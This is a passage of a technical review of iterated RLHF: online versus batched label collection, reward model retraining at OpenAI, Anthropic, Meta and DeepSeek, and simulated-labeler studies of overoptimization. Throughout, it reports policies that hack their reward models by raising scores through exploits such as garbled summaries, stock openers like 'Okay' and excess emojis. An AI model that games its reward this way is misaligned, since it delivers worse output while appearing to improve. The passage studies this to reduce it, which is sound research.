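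N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²).

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before policy training, and N is the final total. Halfway through the 2 million responses, the system was supposed to have three quarters of the labels it would add during training. If the labelers fell behind, policy training paused.

The system retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Each time, it restarted from the original language model with a new output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. It also rescaled the scores to have mean zero and variance one on the original model's responses, since retraining could otherwise change their scale. Between retrainings, the policy trained against a fixed reward.

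In the offline version, labelers compared only responses from the original model, and the reward model stayed frozen throughout policy training. Both versions used 60,000 labels for summarization and 5,000 for style. Three labelers then compared the two versions' responses to each of 1,024 test prompts, and the majority decided.

| Task | Preferred online version | Preferred offline version |
|---|---|---|
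| TL;DR summaries | 64% | 36% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 65% | 35% |
| Positive continuations | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 52% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR instead of 64%. Online collection thus made a difference for summaries but almost none for the style tasks, which Ziegler and colleagues suggest may need very little data.

The summarization result is less certain than it might seem from the number of test prompts, because each version came from a single expensive training run. In another comparison on TL;DR, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so differences between runs may be nearly as large as the advantage of online collection. The online model also scored three points higher on ROUGE for CNN/Daily Mail, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap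 could be largely noise.

Labelers' preferences were also a doubtful measure of quality. The online models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and labelers could quickly check for copying. They preferred the online model's TL;DR summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. Part of the online model's advantage may therefore have come from fitting the labelers' shortcuts more closely. But the offline TL;DR model also had a real flaw, since the researchers found that its summaries were often inaccurate.

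### The cost of online collection

Ziegler and colleagues reported three difficulties with online collection. The software had to coordinate labeling, reward model training and policy training, and a bug in any of them could break the whole run. They also found it hard to work on one component at a time, and often switched to an offline setup to debug. Finally, labels had to come back quickly, which left little time to check them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives a typical limit of about 30 minutes. By the time the labeling company, Scale AI, identified a worker whose labels were poor, the reward model might already have trained on them.

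Quality control became harder as the policy changed. Scale tested its workers by mixing in questions on which trusted labelers had agreed. These questions used responses from the original model, so they looked different from the real ones once the policy had changed. In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the new responses. The final labels were still very noisy. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers less than half the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

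Ziegler and colleagues initially expected online collection to be crucial, so they required the same fast turnaround for the offline labels. Their comparison therefore does not show how well an offline reward model could perform with slower, more careful labeling.

They proposed a compromise for future work: collect a large batch of labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then collect labels on the new policy's outputs and repeat. In support, they cited a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation.

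### Batches and a fixed reward in each run

OpenAI carried out this plan the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They called their approach "offline", a term that in 2019 had meant that all the labels came from the original model. Here, labelers also compared summaries from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches and trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. They then trained each policy against a single fixed reward model.

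The project produced four generations of reward models, rm1 to rm4. Some of the summaries came from best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Added sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | Human writers and a supervised model |
| rm2 | 41,914 | Newer supervised models; best-of-N using rm1 |
| rm3 | 47,145 | PPO policy trained against rm1; best-of-N using rm2 |
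| rm4 | 64,709 | PPO policies trained against rm3; best-of-N using rm3 |

Of the comparisons used to train rm4, 23% (14,680) included a summary from a PPO policy. The final reward model was therefore trained on the kinds of summaries that earlier policies produced after being trained to score well. This cycle resembles the rounds of retraining that Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek later used, but it was less systematic. Stiennon and colleagues say they chose which policies to sample from according to what seemed best at the time. They also started each PPO policy from a supervised model rather than from the previous PPO policy, so the reward model never changed during a policy's training.

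Slower collection gave the researchers time to manage the labelers, about 80 contractors according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. In a sample of two-way comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Most batches also included comparisons between summaries from the same supervised model and summaries written by humans. A change in the labelers' preferences between the two would have revealed that their standards were drifting, but these preferences stayed roughly constant.

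People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. Besides freezing the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, better labels and a supervised starting point, so the improvement over the 2019 results does not show what effect freezing had.

### Too much optimization against a frozen reward model

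Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a policy against a frozen reward model, rm3. They trained several policies with different KL penalties, and labelers compared the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. When a weaker penalty allowed stronger optimization, human preference fell while the predicted preference stayed high. With further optimization, higher scores went with worse summaries. Researchers later used simulations to fit a scaling law to this pattern.

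The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 18 and 14 for the two final policies. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and its summaries of other posts used many of the same odd phrases. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

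The test shows how much the frozen reward model depended on the KL penalty. No policy in the test trained against an updating reward model, so whether updates would have prevented the decline remains unknown.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of comparisons between a supervised model's summaries, but on only 62% of comparisons between the final policy's. The labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%. The final policy's summaries may have been harder for anyone to rank, so distribution shift did not necessarily cause the drop in the reward model's agreement with labelers.

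### Motives for freezing

OpenAI's researchers gave mostly practical reasons for freezing the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues wanted simpler software, easier debugging and better labels, and they considered label quality the main limit on their results. To improve the quality of human data, Stiennon and colleagues moved to collecting it in batches and kept in closer contact with labelers. Neither group reported that a changing reward had made policy training unstable. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times per run in their 2019 system and reported no collapse as a result.

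Stability may still have been a secondary benefit of freezing the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had treated the changing reward as a constraint on their choice of algorithm, and they found training with learned rewards less stable than training with the true reward. That instability could have come from updates to the reward model, errors in it, or both. Easier debugging is related to stability, since a sudden change in the policy's score is easier to explain when the reward function has stayed the same.

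## Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek: reward models retrained in rounds

After 2020, several developers began regularly running RLHF in such rounds of labeling, reward model retraining and policy training, a practice known as iterated RLHF. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a general assistant. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes another version, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied one to mathematics.

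| | Bai and colleagues | *Llama 2* | *DeepSeekMath* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model updates | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | As weekly batches of labels arrived, over five policy versions | Two rounds |
| Source of labels | Crowdworkers | Human annotators | Correctness of the answer |
| Old data kept for the reward model | All of it | All earlier batches, plus public datasets | 10% historical data |
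| Starting point of each new policy | The initial model | The base model | The previous round's policy |
| Reported gain | Crowdworkers preferred the result in a controlled comparison | Rising win rate against ChatGPT | Higher scores on two math benchmarks, mostly from the first round |

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues turned to retraining because their reward models became unreliable at high scores. They had split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimization. They blamed a shortage of high-scoring responses in the reward models' training data.

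A policy optimized for the reward model's score produces such responses. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers chat with their latest policies, which had up to 52 billion parameters, and choose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. This added 22,000 comparisons to the 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from best-of-N sampling. In each round they mixed the new comparisons with the old, then trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so they kept the comparisons varied by deploying policies from several rounds and stages of training at once.

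The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for responses from the initial model, 70% for best-of-N responses and 67% for responses from the RLHF policies. The newest responses were the hardest to rank even after retraining, probably because more of them were good. Overoptimization also persisted after retraining. The policies improved during training, but crowdworkers preferred them less often than the reward model's scores predicted.

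Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from iterated training to earlier ones, but the iterated policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings, each against a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model used only the initial model's responses, and the other used equal shares of initial, best-of-N and RLHF responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

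This is good evidence that a reward model benefits from data on stronger responses. It is weaker evidence about updating the reward model, because both reward models stayed frozen while their policies trained. A third of the better mixture came from best-of-N sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning, so the contribution of the weekly updates alone is unknown. Bai and colleagues add that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would also have made the later labels better.

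### Llama 2 and the loss of earlier skills

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. To limit distribution shift, its researchers wanted labels on the latest policy's responses before each new round. Thomas Scialom, one of the researchers, had earlier led the work on ColdGANs.

The team produced five policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4 they used only rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO and trains each new version to imitate best-of-N answers from the latest 70-billion-parameter policy. After V4, they added PPO on top of rejection sampling.

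Up to V3, each version learned only from answers written by the previous version. The policies kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The researchers then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and report that this largely solved the problem. However, they noticed the decline by reading outputs and give no figures for the recovery.

The reward models' training data had kept the old comparisons throughout, so only the policy's training data was missing earlier examples. Each version of the policy started again from the base model, so it could inherit a skill from earlier versions only through the answers it imitated. If V2's chosen answers contained few good rhymes, V3 had little to learn rhyming from, even if V1 had been good at it.

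The latest Llama 2 policy beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Human evaluators found the two closer, with the 70-billion-parameter model winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%. The number of labels, the set of prompts and the training algorithm all changed between versions, so these results do not isolate the effect of retraining the reward model.

Meta's researchers also checked for overoptimization by scoring their policies with another reward model, trained on a range of public datasets. Its scores did not diverge from those of the main reward models. The researchers suggest that the repeated updates may have helped, but they had no run with a frozen reward model for comparison.

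### DeepSeekMath and a policy that continues

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, an algorithm that uses the average score of a group of responses to the same question as the baseline. GRPO therefore does not need the second large network that PPO trains to estimate expected scores. The trainer subtracts the baseline from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

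In the iterated version, DeepSeek's researchers sampled new solutions from the current policy and labeled them by whether the answer was correct. This labeling needs no human judgment, so each round is much cheaper than at Anthropic or Meta. They then continued training the existing reward model on the new data, mixing in 10% historical data to limit forgetting. In its 2019 system, OpenAI had instead restarted the reward model from the original language model at every update.

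DeepSeek also kept training the same policy against each new reward model, while Anthropic and Meta started afresh with a new policy each time. At the start of each round, DeepSeek's researchers reset the reference model for the KL penalty to the current policy.

The reset changes what the policy is heading toward. Let r₁ and r₂ be the reward models of two successive rounds. With a fixed reference model π₀, the best policy in the second round is proportional to

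π₀ exp(r₂/β),

which does not depend on r₁. With a reset, the first round's optimum becomes the second round's reference, and the best policy is proportional to

π₀ exp(r₁/β) exp(r₂/β) = π₀ exp((r₁ + r₂)/β).

When the reference is reset between rounds, the scores from both rounds add up. In the earlier example with two responses and β at 0.5, if a reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, the optimal policy produces A 88% of the time. Suppose new labels show that this was a mistake, and the retrained reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With a fixed reference, the new optimum is 12% A. With a reset, the two rounds cancel and the optimum is 50% A. If the second reward model instead agrees with the first, the optimum stays at 88% with a fixed reference and rises to 98% with a reset. Resetting lets the policy move further over successive rounds, but it also makes early errors slower to undo.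 Real training may stop well short of either optimum.

DeepSeek's researchers report that two rounds significantly improved performance on the math problem sets GSM8K and MATH, with most of the gain in the first round. They show these gains only as curves. The final model solved 88.2% of GSM8K and 51.7% of MATH, but the researchers do not say how much of this came from iteration. Each round also changed both the reward model and the reference model, so either could have caused the improvement. Later simulations varied restarts and data mixing separately, but none of the three projects did.

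### Two meanings of "online RLHF"

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the cycle in which people label new responses and developers retrain the reward model "Iterated-RLHF" or "Online-RLHF". Other researchers call training online when the policy learns from responses it has just written. By that definition, ordinary PPO against a frozen reward model is online. Bai and colleagues noted that their use of "online" was unconventional because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the same one.

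In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected new responses in each round but kept the reward model fixed. Human labels were too expensive for an open-source project, so they trained the reward model on public preference data and used it in place of human labelers. Training ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the policy on all the pairs collected so far.

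The 8-billion-parameter starting model had a win rate of 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality. Ordinary DPO on a dataset collected in advance raised this to 22.5%, and the three-round version reached 31.3%. The three models scored 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1, respectively, on Arena-Hard, another chat test.

The reward function was the same in all three rounds, so the policy's target did not change. The gain is therefore evidence for training on fresh responses, which PPO and GRPO do anyway, and not for retraining the reward model. Dong and colleagues use the term "online iterative RLHF" both for their own recipe and for the work at Anthropic and Meta, where the reward model was retrained and the target could change.

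Their fixed judge also had limits. Dong and colleagues could push the AlpacaEval score to 44.8%, but performance on academic benchmarks then dropped significantly.

### Disclosures since 2024

Meta continued to retrain its reward model in rounds for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds and trained the reward model each time on all the preference data available, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

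DeepSeek, by contrast, did not use a neural reward model to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained may raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a solution, partly because they would have needed a retraining pipeline.

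*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed account. It covers 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were, and the researchers retrained the reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived. They tested each reward model on every batch, including those collected after its training data. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on comparisons from existing conversations, where guessing would score 50%.

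| Latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model lost 11 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the next batch, and retraining restored its accuracy with almost no loss on older batches. On conversations that annotators themselves held with the model, accuracy on the next batch was only 50% to 55%. These figures support the worry that reward models go out of date quickly. But the product and the annotators' tasks also changed during the project, so the policy's new responses may not have caused the whole drop.

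Retraining did not prevent overoptimization within a round. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while another trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In a test with real users, version 12 reduced engagement depth by 2.9% and barely changed engagement breadth. It also used far more emojis than most versions. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too hard against the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. The other seven versions deployed after the public launch all increased engagement, which is not the same as quality.

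### Dynalize: a fixed reward model with changing penalties

A developer can also change the reward without retraining the reward model. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced Dynalize, which leaves the reward model frozen and adds written penalties while the policy trains. The reward at step t is

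r(x,y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply to y).

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores to find undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then propose one new penalty, such as one for opening replies with "Okay". A smaller language model checks every training response against the current list of penalties. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it. The reward is therefore nonstationary, since a reply that opens with "Okay" loses half a point once that penalty takes effect.

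Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counseling, the reward model had learned from psychologists' judgments, and a separate benchmark, MindEval, measured quality. In creative writing, the reward model had learned from readers' preferences between stories, and the separate benchmark was EQ-Bench.

| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
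|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while scores on both benchmarks fell from their peaks. Eventually about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize reached higher peaks and then declined slightly on both tasks, much less than training with the reward model alone. It was compared only with training that had no penalties, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from updating the list. A fixed list of the same penalties, applied from the beginning, might have worked equally well.

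The researchers then tested whether retraining the reward model could make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counseling responses, each matching a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty with another that triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the retrained reward model alone.

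The retrained reward model predicted preferences on the test set no better than the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), so its accuracy did not reveal the new exploits. But the model was retrained only once, and the new labels came from the penalty checks and the old reward model's scores. In iterated RLHF, people would have judged the new policy's responses, and their labels could have penalized exploits that were not yet on the list.

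## Simulated human feedback: what retraining in rounds changes

Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek retrained their reward models in rounds, but they usually changed other things at the same time, so their results do not isolate the effect of retraining. Researchers can run more controlled comparisons when a large reward model replaces human labelers. Labels then cost very little, and researchers can repeat the same experiment with several random seeds. They can also measure the policy's true quality at any point in training, because the large model defines it.

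### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this set-up at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the company's InstructGPT project, scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score counted as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a frozen proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which was not used in training.

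The proxy is deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a small proxy has the same difficulty with a large gold model.

The simulation leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Leo Gao suggests that this mismatch may be most of what makes it hard to specify the right goal for an AI system. A gold model's scoring also stays constant, whereas the ratings from OpenAI's labelers drifted in an early version of its 2019 project.

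### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. For policies trained with PPO, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The reward starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the formula to the measured curves. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means that they fade sooner. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, which earlier formulas also called β.

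The peak follows from the derivative,

R′(d) = α − β log d − β.

Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the gold reward is highest at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At this distance, the bracket in the formula equals β, so the peak reward is β times the distance. The reward then falls back to zero at a distance of exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, the gold reward peaks at about 5 when d = e³, or about 20. At a distance of about 55, the policy is no better than when it started. The proxy's score meanwhile keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d.

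Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so even a modest drop in β moves it a lot. In the example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 20 to 55 and raises the reward there from 5 to 11.

More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

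Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold reward at a given KL distance stayed the same, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward followed a different curve, d(α − βd). The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The PPO formula also extrapolated well to larger distances, but it has a known fault at very small ones, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero and no real training run could match that.

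### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of iterated RLHF, which they did not test. They assumed that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d from its starting point. The second assumption reflects their observation that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew steadily.

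Each round then contributes R(d/k), and the total is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Covering the same distance in k rounds instead of one adds β d log k. The gain arises because each new reward model is trained on the current policy's responses. The logarithm, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data, therefore resets each round.

The table continues the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, for a total distance of 20.1.

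| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 15.5 |

Retraining in four rounds more than doubles the reward without moving the policy any farther. Each successive round adds less (the second adds 3.5, the third 2.0 and the fourth 1.4), but the predicted total has no upper limit. That cannot be right. The formula overstates the gain at small distances, and each round covers a smaller distance as the number of rounds grows. Gao and colleagues therefore say that their prediction holds only up to some number of rounds, which they could not determine.

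### Noise and unfamiliar responses

The added term contains β but not α. Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error, using a classification of the ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target.

One kind, called regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. Suppose that the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Responses with high scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If both parts follow a normal distribution, a gain in the proxy's score brings an expected gain in gold reward of

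proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is real. This fraction stays the same as the score rises, so this kind of noise slows improvement but cannot cause a decline. The researchers associate this effect with α.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that length is always good. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, some of them far too long. Errors like this can make the gold reward fall, and the researchers attribute β mostly to them.

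A new round of labels would include some of the overlong answers, so the next reward model could learn where length stops helping. But it would also learn from a limited number of comparisons, and if its scores were as noisy as before, the same fraction of each gain would be due to noise. This is why iterated RLHF is predicted, in leogao's summary, to reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart.

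The effects may not separate neatly. When a reader raised this doubt in the discussion below that summary, the reply on the paper's behalf granted that only some of the noise can be separated and that the rest is "a bit blurry". The prediction also depends on α staying constant. If developers keep the labels from every round, each reward model learns from more data than the last, which should reduce the noise too.

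### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several rounds directly. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The policy was much smaller than those in commercial use, but Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

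Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model determined which was better.
2. A new reward model trained on these comparisons, either alone or together with earlier ones. It always started from the same initial model.
3. The policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 PPO steps, during which the reward model stayed frozen.

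The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, which let the policy move far enough to overoptimize. The researchers tracked the gold score on 2,000 other instructions. They ran one variant with four random seeds and the others with eight.

They varied three design choices, usually one at a time.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | All rounds pooled; the latest round only; an equal sample from every round, with the total kept at the size of one round |
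| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model; the mean or the minimum of all the reward models' scores; a single model with averaged parameters |
| Starting point of the policy | The original supervised model; the last policy; a point between the last policy and its own starting point |

When labels were pooled and the policy restarted from the supervised model, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed in each round, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. Most variants improved little after the third round.

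Some overoptimization remained after four rounds, whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose. They detected it by comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since two reward models can agree on average but differ on the highest-scoring responses. The distributions diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, though fastest in the first.

### Pooled labels and fresh labels

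Pooling all the labels gave the best results, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on an equal sample from every round did slightly better than training on the latest labels alone. Ensuring that the sample covered every instruction helped only a little more. Pooling takes more computation because the training set grows by 1,000 comparisons per round. Over four rounds, with one pass through the data in each, the reward models process a total of 10,000 comparisons, compared with 4,000 with only the latest labels.

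The pooled reward model had the advantage of learning from more comparisons and a wider range of policies. By the fourth round it had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two kinds still had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to be useful at all, so the larger number alone could matter a great deal, although their models and data were different. Wolf and colleagues also attribute the advantage of pooling over sampling to the larger training set. They did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have shown how much of the benefit required new rounds.

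The variant with only the latest labels gives cleaner evidence for retraining. In the fourth round, its reward model had the same number of comparisons as in the first, and its policy started from the same supervised model. The only difference was that the comparisons came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative. In the fourth, it stayed positive, as it did with pooled and sampled labels. Fresh labels therefore prevented the worst overoptimization without adding more labels. However, this is the variant with four seeds, and discarding old labels carries a risk, since the new reward model might no longer penalize earlier mistakes and the policy could return to them.

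The value of additional labels should in any case diminish. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much gold reward any policy can gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. One part depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels give no information about any others. Even with perfect labels, a policy can do no better than the best relevant response among those 2M. If rewards are independent and normally distributed, the best of m responses lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

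If p is 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises this limit by 4.5%, and going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by 1.6%. Noisy labels do not change the limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of the same shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

The result covers a single round, and it concerns the highest reward a policy could reach, not how far the reward falls if the policy trains too long. It fits the flattening that Wolf and colleagues observed, but it does not explain why retraining prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues also recommend that developers let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With few labels, a policy should then stay close to its starting point, and many more labels would justify moving it only slightly farther.

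### Combining old and new reward models

Keeping the old reward models is another way to preserve information from earlier labels. With 70 million parameters per reward model, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models gave roughly the same gold reward as using the latest one alone.

With reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of their scores worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to the results from pooled labels. The minimum gives a response a high reward only if every reward model scores it highly, so an error in one model is harder to exploit. But every reward model has to score every response during policy training, which shifts computation from training the reward models to running them.

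### Restarting or continuing the policy

Starting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Restarting discards what the previous policy learned, including its exploits, so the new policy benefits from earlier rounds only through the reward model. Combining restarts with pooled labels worked best here, and Anthropic had used the same combination in 2022.

Continuing from the last policy gave the worst results. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that restarted each round, with labels sampled in the same way, improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of entropy. After long optimization, the policy's responses become very similar, so it explores little. Similar responses also tend to get similar scores, which shrinks the policy gradient.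 The continuing policy was run only with sampled labels, so these runs do not show whether pooled labels would have prevented the failure.

The compromise was to start each new round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round. Policies that started this way improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model. They did not catch up with the restarted policies within four rounds, and the runs that had overoptimized most severely never recovered.

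### The prediction and the experiment

Gao and colleagues assumed a policy that keeps moving outward from round to round, which resembles the continuing policy, the one that did worst. If the policy restarts each round, distances do not accumulate across rounds. With constant coefficients, each round would repeat the first one's curve, and their formula would predict no benefit from retraining. The restarted policies did improve, so the coefficients must have changed, presumably because later reward models were more accurate on the responses that the policy reached.

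The continuing policy's poor results do not refute the formula, because Wolf and colleagues let their policies run far past the peak. In the four-round example, each round covers a distance of 5 and stops well short of the peak at 20. If each round covered a distance of 55, it would add nothing, and a longer round would make the policy worse. Continuing might work if developers stopped every round early, which Wolf and colleagues stress for policies that do not restart.

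Their experiments have limits besides model size. The labels came from a reward model with fixed standards, and 1,000 comparisons per round is far fewer than the tens of thousands in OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects. The reward model was also frozen within each round, so the policy was trained against four fixed targets in sequence, and the results are weak evidence about judges that update at every step. Some newer methods update the reward model more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes lightweight updates that use information from the policy.

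Repeated rounds may also fail to converge on a stable reward model, one that stays the same when developers retrain it on the policy it produced. Wolf and colleagues point out that the usual proof of convergence does not apply, because a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy.

### A continuing policy that improved

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had better results with a policy that continued. Their method needs no new labels. After each stage of policy training, they retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give each one a weight,

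π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x) / (π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the supervised model that wrote the responses. Comparisons between responses that the current policy would be likely to write therefore count for more. The next stage continues from the current policy, which also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty.

They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as labeler and judge. The table shows, for one random seed, how often the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

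| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with a frozen reward model | 59.6% |
| The same, with the KL reference moved to a later policy | 67.5% |
| Two stages of the full method | 68.6% |
| Three stages | 71.7% |
| Four stages | 74.4% |
| Five stages | 74.9% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the reward model fixed produced about two thirds of the gain over the first three stages. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

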